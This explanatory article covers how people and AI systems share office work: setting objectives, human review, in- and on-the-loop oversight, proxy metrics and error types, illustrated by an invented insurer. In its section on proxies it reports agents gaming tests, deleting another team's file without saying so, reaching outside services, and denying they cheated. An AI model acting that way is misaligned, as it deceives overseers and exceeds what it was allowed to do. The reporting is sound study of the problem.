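# Human-AI collaboration at work: who sets the goals, who checks the results and who answers for them

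## What it means to share work with an AI system

In human-AI collaboration at work, an AI system does part of a task and people do the rest. For example, a hospital runs software that marks suspicious areas on scans, and a radiologist writes the diagnosis. A programmer describes a function, a language model (a program that produces text or code from written instructions) writes it, and the programmer decides whether to keep it. Typically the software finds, sorts and writes, while people set the goals, check the results and answer for them. Organisations tend to present the human part as a safeguard, but whether it works as one depends on what the person has to check and what happens if they do nothing.

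### Four kinds of help, and what an agent adds

Most of what AI systems do in offices is retrieval, drafting, classification or suggestion. Retrieval means finding material that already exists, such as every contract with a termination clause that a lawyer specifies. Drafting means producing something new, such as a reply to a customer's complaint. Classification means assigning a case to a category, as an email filter does when it moves a message to the spam folder. Suggestion means proposing what to do, as when a shop's stock system recommends ordering forty cartons of milk and the manager changes the order to thirty.

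A single product often does all four, but they are worth separating because they leave the person with different things to check. A spam label is either right or wrong, whereas a two-page letter can be right in most places, wrong in one and badly judged in tone throughout. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how such output made checking harder. With older systems, the overseer looked at one output, such as a risk score, and asked whether it was correct. Long text and code often have no single correct answer to compare against, and they may contain invented material written as confidently as the rest.

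Recommending an action is different from deciding to take it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates four stages: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a lender's software estimates that a customer will probably miss a payment (prediction) and proposes freezing the account (recommendation). Somebody adopts the proposal (decision), and the account is frozen (execution). Each stage raises its own question: whether the prediction is accurate and fair, whether the recommendation had legitimate grounds, whether the person who adopted it used judgement or acted by reflex, and whether anyone had authorised the action and can undo it.

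An agent can cover several of these stages by itself. It is an AI system that plans and takes several actions with tools to reach a goal someone has given it. An ordinary chatbot can describe flights to Lisbon, but an agent with a browser and a payment card can also buy the ticket. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes agents from simpler applications by their components. A simple application has a language model, instructions and sometimes a memory. An agent adds planning, plus tools that let it write to a file, update a database or make a payment.

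IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what it has permission to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps. The two vary separately. An agent that plans freely but can only read one database can do little direct damage to that database, whereas one that follows a rigid procedure can still send a wrong email to every customer on a list. Mistakes can also spread between agents. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain produces a false inventory figure, and the agents after it order far too much stock or far too little. A person who checks only the final order sees a plausible number and can miss the error. Checking every step is difficult because, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, agents produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

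### Three human roles

Someone has to set the objective by deciding what the system's work should achieve, what counts as a good result and which limits apply. Someone else, or the same person, has to act as the reviewer, who checks whether a particular letter, label or proposal is right and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. A reviewer's decision to reject or change what the AI proposed is called an override. Someone also has to be accountable, which means having a duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask and to bear the consequences.

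One person can fill all three roles. A novelist who asks a language model for a synopsis knows what the synopsis is for, reads it and sends it out under their own name. In organisations the roles come apart easily:

- A department head who approves sixty expense claims with one click has signed for them, and will have to explain them to an auditor, without having judged any.
- A freelance translator who corrects a machine translation of a safety manual judges every sentence. The manufacturer decided what the manual had to cover, and an injured customer will go to the manufacturer for an explanation.
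- A consultant who writes the criteria by which a bank's software flags suspicious payments has set an objective. The consultant leaves when the contract ends and never sees a flagged payment.
- A hospital's chief executive may have to answer for a misread scan, having neither chosen the software's settings nor looked at the image.

Some of this separation is deliberate and sensible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hospital. A radiologist who thinks the AI has misread a scan overrides it, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a governance committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients. The committee is badly placed to notice one patient's tumour, and a radiologist would struggle to see a pattern spread over a thousand scans. IMDA divides responsibility in a similar way inside a company.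 Leaders set the goals and the permitted uses of agents, product teams design and test them, and employees are responsible for using them properly. The organisation that deploys the agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does.

Other rules make the person who checks the results also answer for them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets terms for customers of the company's Claude models, has a section on high-risk uses, including medicine, credit and insurance. Before an AI recommendation in these areas becomes a decision or reaches someone who might rely on it, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. A company could still name a qualified reviewer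 but leave that person too little time to read the output.

Darapaneni and colleagues work through such a case. Their imaginary lender uses an agent that proposes restructuring loans, sending accounts to collection or freezing them, and a human reviews about three hundred proposals a day. The agent turns out to have treated women's accounts more harshly than others at equal risk, and the reviewer had approved the freezes. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that these approvals do not move accountability from the lender to the reviewer. This is their position, not a court's ruling, but it illustrates well the difference between the reviewer's task of evaluating proposals and the duty to answer to customers, which the lender had all along.

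Agents can also bring the roles back together. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person using an agent is also its overseer, who has to grant permissions, check the agent's steps and foresee what might go wrong. This is awkward because the person best placed to stop the agent is also the one who most wants it to finish.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. A person is in the loop if they must approve each AI output or action before it takes effect, and on the loop if the AI acts by itself while they watch and can step in. A person over the loop sets objectives and limits and reviews overall results rather than individual cases.

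The spatial picture is vague, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test of whether the output would take effect without the person. If it would not, the person is a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a switch. Suppose a company's software issues refunds. Under one design, each refund waits for a clerk's approval; under another, it goes out after thirty minutes unless the clerk vetoes it. When the clerk is away, refunds stop under the first design but continue under the second, even though the two may look almost alike on the clerk's screen and an older scale that ranks automation by degree lists them as neighbouring steps.

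The same person can have different kinds of control over different functions of one machine. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but the driver still has a form of control if they can adjust its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting later. Baum and Laux count such advance limits, along with the periodic review of logs, as special kinds of on-the-loop involvement. In the vocabulary above, both are over the loop, because they shape future decisions but cannot change one that has already taken effect.

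A person can hold any of these positions without thinking about the decisions. Somebody who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop by definition, even if they read nothing. Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. They argue that an attentive monitor who is free to ignore routine cases may provide better oversight than someone who approves every case perfunctorily. They therefore interpret the European Union's legal requirement for effective human oversight as requiring more than a human's presence in the process.

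Usage varies a good deal, and readers of policies and sales material should expect that.

- PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. Its example is a driver who alters a navigation system's route during the trip.
- The same framework has a category for no human oversight of individual decisions, "out of the loop". The ride-hailing company Grab put its trip allocation there, because it made more than 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor match seldom hurt anyone.
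- *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds "human-in-command", for people who keep ultimate authority over a system.
- Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* has a looser definition, under which humans "may provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions".

By that last standard, a person who occasionally corrects a system's mistakes is in the loop, even when most outputs take effect before anyone sees them. A company can then say a system has a human in the loop without telling its customers whether anyone approves their case.

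Practice seems to be moving away from having humans approve every case. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that keeping humans in the loop is the present default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop. One, from the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and remove them gradually as confidence in the system grew. Defence was an exception, as one participant's national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

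IMDA lists four levels of human involvement for agents. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only at critical points or failures, for example before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The two middle levels put a person in the loop for some actions and at most on the loop for others, so it makes more sense to ask how a person is involved in a particular action than in a whole system. IMDA does not simply choose the first level for every agent because continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes unworkable at scale. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Singapore IMDA updates Model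 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the agency revised the guidance in May 2026 and added case studies, some of them on automation bias. This is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over other evidence or to miss what the automation did not flag.

### An invented insurer

In this invented example, a health insurer receives 1,000 requests a day to pay for patients' treatment. For each request, an AI system retrieves the patient's record, classifies the request, suggests approval or denial and drafts the letter. Five reviewers each work seven hours a day, and one of them must approve each letter before it goes out. In 3% of cases, the AI suggests denying a treatment that the insurer's rules cover or approving one that they exclude.

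This insurer could truthfully tell patients and regulators that it has a human in the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the comfort people take from that phrase. They compare its indiscriminate use to greenwashing, because it makes a system look good while obscuring what the human does and what results from it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Having a reviewer approve decisions could help a patient at this insurer in two ways. The reviewer could catch a wrong denial before the letter goes out, and the approval could mean that somebody can explain the decision and has to bear the consequences. Approval might achieve either of these without the other, or neither. Under what conditions does a person's approval improve the result, or make someone truly answerable for it?

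## Setting the objective

A reviewer at the invented insurer needs a standard to judge whether a denial is wrong. If the insurer has asked only for speed, a quick denial is a good denial, and the reviewer who approves it has done the job. Whether approval can improve the result therefore depends partly on the goal that someone set, or failed to set, before the AI system wrote its first letter.

A usable objective has a goal, limits on how to reach it, priorities for cases where two good things conflict, and a test of success. An instruction, such as "Draft a letter to this patient," is narrower because it specifies only the next task. A system can follow it exactly and still produce a letter that helps nobody. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal, such as the average number of hours between a request and the insurer's letter. Managers understandably like such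 figures because a computer can easily count hours, whereas a clinician has to review the file to find out whether a denial was correct.

### Rewriting "reduce processing time"

Suppose a manager at the insurer asks only for shorter processing times. A denial takes 4 hours on average and an approval takes 12, because the system often has to wait for a hospital to send a missing document. With 900 approvals and 100 denials a day, the average is 11.2 hours. Then the system starts to deny incomplete requests instead of waiting, and 200 requests a day that would have been approved are denied. The average drops to 9.6 hours, a 14% improvement on the manager's chart, but 200 patients a day go without treatment that the insurer had agreed to pay for.

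The manager can repair the objective in four steps.

1. Name the goal: "Give every patient the decision our rules require, sooner than we do now." The 200 denials now count as failures, but nothing on the chart would reveal them.
2. Add limits: "Do not deny a request because a document is missing. Ask the hospital for it, and do not alter the patient's record." An outsider can now spot a breach in a single case, by finding a denial with an incomplete file behind it.
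3. Set priorities: "If speed and correctness conflict, choose correctness. Urgent treatment goes ahead of routine treatment." Without this line, whoever configures the software settles the conflict, probably without knowing that there was one.
4. Fix the test: "Every week, a clinician who has not seen the AI's suggestions decides a random sample of denied requests again, and reports every disagreement to the head of claims. Processing time runs until the patient's last appeal ends."

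A large enough weekly sample reveals a breach even to people who were not looking for one. If one denial in ten is wrongful, a sample of 50 will almost certainly contain at least one (the chance of missing them all is 0.9^50, about 0.5%). If one in a hundred is wrongful, a sample of 50 misses them all about 60% of the time, and the clinician needs to review roughly 300 denials for a 95% chance of finding one. Including appeals in the measured time also helps, because a hasty denial that is appealed then counts as slow. But patients who give up never appeal, so their cases are still recorded as taking four hours.

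### Why proxies fail under pressure

The manager's chart illustrates Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975. At the insurer, short processing times accompanied good work as long as nobody aimed for them, because complete files and clear rules made decisions both quick and correct. Rewarding short times leads to denials, because denying a claim is the easiest way to process it quickly. The harder the manager pushes for speed, the more of the improvement comes from decisions that are quick but wrong. Staff with targets do this too, but an agent can try many more ways to get a good score than a clerk would think of.

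Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent, the definition given in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026). In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and in 62.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, and between 16.6% and 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights.

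One of these agents had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Anyone who checked only the free space would have called the task a success.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the exact order of the leading models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. As Faisal notes, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason to want figures from another source.

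The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All of them cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute counted as cheating any step outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as looking up an existing answer or attacking a system that was not the target. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). In one run, a set-up error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The institute warns against reading a human-like intent to deceive into any of this behaviour. Whoever writes an objective should therefore include what to do when the goal is out of reach,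 which will usually be to stop and report.

Rejecting a bad output does not fix the objective behind it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still did after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If a reviewer at the insurer rejects one improper denial letter, the next agent may still find the same shortcut in the shared record.

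Keeping part of the test hidden from agents therefore makes sense, as the clinician's weekly sample does. The choice of model also matters. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, so task wording cannot explain the range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

Users seem to complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that game a test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and 6.0% reward hacking. Nobody verified the incidents, and people post about what annoyed them, so these shares don't show how often each problem occurs. They are still some reason to spend as much effort on limiting what an agent may do as on designing the test for its work.

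### When to act, ask or do nothing

Even a careful objective doesn't settle every case. The insurer's agent might find a request that looks like a duplicate of last week's, and it could close the request, ask a clerk or leave it alone. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed deciding such cases by expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. In a lecture on interaction design, Mutlu mentions LookOut, the email assistant in which Horvitz tested the idea. LookOut decided when to help schedule a meeting.

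Knowt's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a set of student notes on Horvitz's paper, gives the equations. The system either acts or does not, and the user either has the goal that the action would serve or does not. This makes four outcomes, each with a utility *u* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal, then:

- expected utility of acting = *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)
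- expected utility of not acting = *p* × *u*(no act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(no act, no goal)

The system should act when *p* is above the threshold at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. Asking is a third option with its own utilities, and the system should take whichever of the three has the highest expected utility.

For the possible duplicate, the insurer might choose these invented values:

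| | It is a duplicate | It is a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Leave it open | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ask a clerk | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Closing a new request is the worst outcome, because the patient's request is lost. Leaving a duplicate open wastes a clerk's work, and asking takes a minute whether or not the request is a duplicate. If the request is 80% likely to be a duplicate, closing it is worth 0.8, leaving it open 0.68 and asking 0.9, so the agent should ask. With these values, it should leave the request open below 25%, ask between 25% and 90%, and close it above 90%. If it could not ask, it should close the request above about 71%. If the clerks are so busy that interrupting them lowers the value of asking to 0.75, the agent should ask only between 62.5% and 75%.

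A patent that Horvitz filed in April 1999 separates automatic actions from suggested actions that need the user's approval. Only suggested actions put the user in the loop, so the rule for choosing between the two decides the user's role case by case. The rule depends on well-calibrated probabilities. An agent that estimates 95% but is right 70% of the time will close requests that it should have asked about. The rule also assumes that the user has a definite goal and that the system just cannot see it.

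### How seventeen developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked on separate teams at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. All 17 used coding agents for their jobs at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers sought out heavy users because they expected less experienced users to have more trouble with the same problems.

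Developers did some of their oversight before the agent had a task. They wrote standing instructions, barred certain code libraries and listed files the agent must never delete, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call a priori control. The effort varied a lot. One developer kept improving a file of base instructions and called it the "most important asset", while another just used the default settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they did, in one case because a different team had set up the agent.

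Co-planning came next. The developer and agent worked out a plan together and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Developers did this to reduce later review and repair, but they found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One gave the example of asking for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent follows the instruction by writing code that always stops at T, but the developer wants a setting for how long to stop and hasn't said so.

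Hardly anyone watched the agent while it worked. Developers glanced at the logs or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small to be worth watching. Intervening did not work well, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of the conversation was about checking the result afterwards. Developers checked more strictly when more was at stake. One who was working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, but another, who was building a prototype for a demonstration, was content to let the agent "run wild". Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code, and because each correction could change something elsewhere, so they had to reread everything.

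So they took shortcuts, and the study describes four:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had then done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, diagrams and the names of functions instead of reading the code.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar ground. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language new to them a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another took comfort when two different agents gave similar answers.

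Dhanorkar and colleagues call these necessary adaptations and reject the word "lazy". That seems fair to the developers, who could not have read everything. But passing a test is only a proxy for meeting the objective, and agents sometimes cheat on tests they can see. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured what the product manager or designer "really wants".

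The study cannot show how often a shortcut let an error through, because it records what developers said, not what happened to their code. The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the division into forms of oversight partly reflects their questions. Longer tasks would probably make monitoring harder to skip.

### Discovering the criteria by seeing the output

The developer's condition requires people to know what they want before they see it, and often they do not. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed people grading the output of language models. The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they had to grade outputs, and explain why the bad ones were bad, to find their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Grades could also mislead, because participants sometimes graded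 an output as bad to be consistent with their earlier grades, not because they believed it was bad.

If this is how people work, they can't write a complete objective in advance. A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found the same behaviour. Both experts and lay users refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing outputs, while some of their earlier themes faded. The researchers were less sure what this meant, and asked whether people were learning what mattered or merely reacting to the particular outputs they saw. Both could happen at the insurer. After reading ten draft denials, a reviewer might add a rule that each letter must state the deadline for an appeal, which every patient needs to know. The same reviewer might also ban the word "regrettably" because three of the ten happened to use it.

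The objection is strong for drafts, because tone and clarity are hard to specify before a letter exists. It is much weaker for limits, since the insurer knew before seeing the first letter that it must not deny treatment its own rules cover. An organisation can therefore set the limits at the start and develop its criteria for quality in stages.

In a first stage, the insurer might use 50 old requests and send no letters. Reviewers read the drafts and amend the criteria, then a colleague who has not seen those drafts applies the new criteria to 50 others. A criterion that only made sense for the first batch should look odd on the second. Teachers have a similar problem with AI-written feedback on students' programs. In the early research for *ValiAssist* (2026), instructors hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they could not tell whether it would hold beyond the case they had based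 it on. The resulting tool shows which conditions each piece of feedback met and lets the instructor refine the criterion with more examples before giving final approval.

People can also correct the objective when they review the agent's plan. A plan gives them something concrete to react to before the agent has done any damage, and users reject plans far more often than single permission requests. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. The developers who treated it as a record of the work couldn't notice when the agent departed from it, so someone still has to compare the result with the plan.

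Revisions also need a record of who made each change, when, why, and which output prompted it. Otherwise, an insurer that finds too many wrongful denials can redefine "wrongful" and present the change as an improvement. A sensible rule would let reviewers tighten a criterion themselves, but require anyone who wants to loosen a limit to get agreement from someone who gains nothing from the change.

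### Whose objective it is

The manager wants lower costs, the reviewer wants a queue that a person can finish and decisions that a person can defend, and the patient wants the treatment, so they would fill in the table of utilities differently. The 0.6 for leaving a duplicate open reflects a clerk's wasted work. A patient loses nothing when a duplicate stays open and would write 1.0. Leaving a request open would then be better than closing it unless it was certain to be a duplicate. Horvitz's rule gives a clear answer with either set of values but doesn't help choose between them.

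The employer has the best claim to set the goal, since it pays for the work and has to answer for it. But the goal should not conflict with what the employer already owes to others. A patient is entitled to the cover they bought, and no speed target should override that, though they cannot insist that the insurer approve everything, because other customers pay for that. Reviewers have a different kind of claim, because they see the cases in which the objective leads to bad decisions. They need a formal way to propose a revision, and permission to hold a letter in the meantime. If they quietly apply their own standards instead, two patients with the same illness and policy will get different answers.

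There is little evidence about how organisations settle such conflicts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people who use agents, not the people affected by the resulting software, and the developer who wanted perfect tests was thinking of the product manager's wishes. Those wishes are a proxy for what users need, just as a claims manager's wishes are a proxy for what patients are owed. The insurer could narrow the gap between the two by asking patients' representatives to help write the limits and choose cases for the weekly test, before the manager sets any target for speed.

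## Dividing retrieval, drafting, classification and suggestion

Once the insurer has an objective, it must decide how much of each request to hand to the AI system. The system could do everything up to the reviewer's signature, or it could only find the patient's records. Engineers have argued about choices like this since the 1950s, when the machines were autopilots and air traffic control equipment.

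### From a list of strengths to levels and stages

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements comparing people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. People appeared to be better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and with precise force, routine repetition, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. A designer who took the list literally would give each job to whichever side does it better.

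Parts of Fitts's list are now out of date, because retrieval software handles much long-term storage and recall, and classifiers detect many patterns. Fitts and his co-authors partly expected this, writing that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They also urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand. By 1962, Fitts was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

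Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced the two columns with a scale. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles whose control was shared between a person and a computer. In the best-known version of their ten levels, the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests one course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 it ignores the person. Of the two refund designs described earlier, the one that requires a clerk's approval is at level 5 and the one with a thirty-minute veto is at level 6.

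A single level of automation poorly describes software that searches on its own but leaves every decision to a person. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided automation into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action.

Retrieval, classification and suggestion fit these stages fairly well. Retrieval acquires information, classification analyses it, and suggestion belongs to the selection of a decision. A spam filter that also moves the message carries out the action too. Drafting is harder to place. Summarising a patient's record is analysis, but writing a letter that refuses treatment completes most of an action, because the letter then only has to be sent. The system also can't write that letter without first selecting refusal as the decision. An insurer that says its AI "only drafts the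 letters" may therefore have automated the decision as well.

### Does automating one part change the rest?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject dividing work by lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Such lists assume that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the other parts unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a table of who does what leaves out the main effect. They would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

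The insurer's reviewers could run into this problem. A reviewer who used to search the patient's record by hand would come across an old operation, an allergy and a family doctor's letter before deciding. Now the reviewer reads five documents that the system picked out. The reviewer still decides the request, but knows less about the patient when doing so. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) quotes an engineer who noticed a similar loss in programming. Someone who looks for a fault by hand reads a lot of material that doesn't help find it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works".

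Parasuraman and colleagues replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had made factual and conceptual errors in describing their framework. They also defended three concepts that Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel had dismissed as folk models: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what the system is doing), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three and had done so in many experiments. This is a good answer to the charge of being unscientific, but a less direct one to the point about substitution. De Winter and Dodou add the practical complaint that advice to make people and machines into a good team doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate the search. They defend Fitts's list as a rough theory of what gets automated, not as a design method.

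In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies that varied the degree of automation (DOA). With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they had been less aware of what was going on. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The results support Dekker and Woods's claim that automation changes the human's part, but they also show that experimenters can measure by how much.

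Those studies included few professional operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that models of levels and stages describe behaviour in complex systems, looked for the effect in data from nuclear control-room crews and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested the failure of a plant valve, while the software assisting the crew kept working, and good software should help with a faulty valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. These criticisms are fair, but they show only that the test was weak. It is still unclear whether the effect holds in real control rooms, and office work resembles the laboratory tasks even less.

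The insurer should consider what work is left for the reviewer after the AI has done its part. That work is mostly checking, and how to check depends on the mistakes the AI tends to make.

### How each kind of help goes wrong

| Kind of help | Typical error | What reveals it | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Leaves out something relevant | A different search, or a sample of what the first search rejected | Look outside the results |
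| Drafting | Invents a detail or smooths over a doubt | The source documents | Trace the draft's claims to the source, then look for what the draft lost |
| Classification | Puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold | Separate counts of false alarms and misses | Decide what each error costs and set the threshold |
| Suggestion | Pulls the reviewer's judgement towards it | Decisions by people who have not seen it | Form a view before looking |

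Suppose 50 of a firm's 400 contracts contain a termination clause that its lawyer wants. The AI finds 40 contracts, all of which contain the clause. The lawyer reads them and finds no mistake, but cannot tell from them that ten are missing. The search has a precision of 100% (everything it found is relevant) and a recall of 80% (it found four-fifths of what is relevant), but the lawyer can measure only the precision by reading the results.

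To learn about recall, the lawyer could read a random 60 of the 360 rejected contracts, which gives an 84% chance of finding at least one of the missing ten, or search again by another method. If the second search finds 45 relevant contracts and 36 of them were already in the first set, the first search probably found about 36/45, or 80%, of the total. Its 40 results then imply about 50 relevant contracts. This assumes the two searches miss different things. If neither can read scanned pages, the estimate of 50 will be too low.

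Invented details are the better-known fault of drafts, and lawyers have taken invented citations into court. A reviewer can catch them by tracing each name, number and quotation to a source. Missing doubt is harder to notice. Suppose a doctor writes that a scan was inconclusive and should be repeated in six weeks, and the draft says that the scan "did not show evidence of disease". The wording is defensible, but it omits the doubt on which the patient's claim depended. A reviewer who starts with the draft and looks up its claims could approve that sentence, while one who starts with the doctor's note and looks for the repeat scan in the draft would see that it is missing.

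Overall accuracy is a bad guide to a classifier's performance because its two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 1,000 daily requests are urgent. Treating a routine request as urgent wastes 10 minutes, while leaving an urgent one in the ordinary queue does as much harm as losing 500 minutes. With a strict threshold, the system flags 40 requests, of which 15 are urgent. There are 25 false alarms and 5 misses, so accuracy is 97% and the total loss is 2,750 minutes. With a looser threshold, the system flags 150 requests and catches 19 of the 20 urgent ones. Accuracy drops to about 87%, but the total loss also drops, to 1,810 minutes.

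Flagging a request is worthwhile when the probability that it is urgent exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here that threshold is 10/510, or about 2%. Most flags will therefore be false alarms even if the system is working as it should, and a reviewer who is tired of them may ask for the stricter setting. That reviewer never sees the missed requests, because they are in the other queue. Sending borderline cases to a person helps only if the system can recognise them.

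A suggestion can bias reviewers before they check it. A reviewer who has read "deny" opens the file with an answer in mind, so their agreement is no longer an independent second opinion. If reviewers accept 98% of suggestions, the suggestions may be excellent or the reviewers may just be following them. The clinician who re-decides a weekly sample of cases without seeing the AI's suggestions gives the insurer a way to tell which.

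### How often models guess

A system that doesn't know a fact can abstain or guess. If it abstains, a person can see the gap and fill it, but if it guesses, the reviewer has one more plausible sentence to check.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test factual recall and whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The researchers' employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it failed to answer correctly.

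As of late 2026, the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* are about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and for Gemini 4 Argon. The next lowest is 8%, for the small model LFM3-1.7B, so a model doesn't have to be large to abstain. Martindale (2026) also reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), fewer hallucinations were one reason Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index.

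The guessing rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% would not mean that half of its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%. A hypothetical model with that accuracy and a guessing rate of 50% would answer 10.5% of all questions wrongly. Another with 50% accuracy and a guessing rate of 4% would answer only 2% wrongly, but it would leave 48% for a person to answer. The better choice depends on how hard it is to look up the answers and how serious a wrong answer would be.

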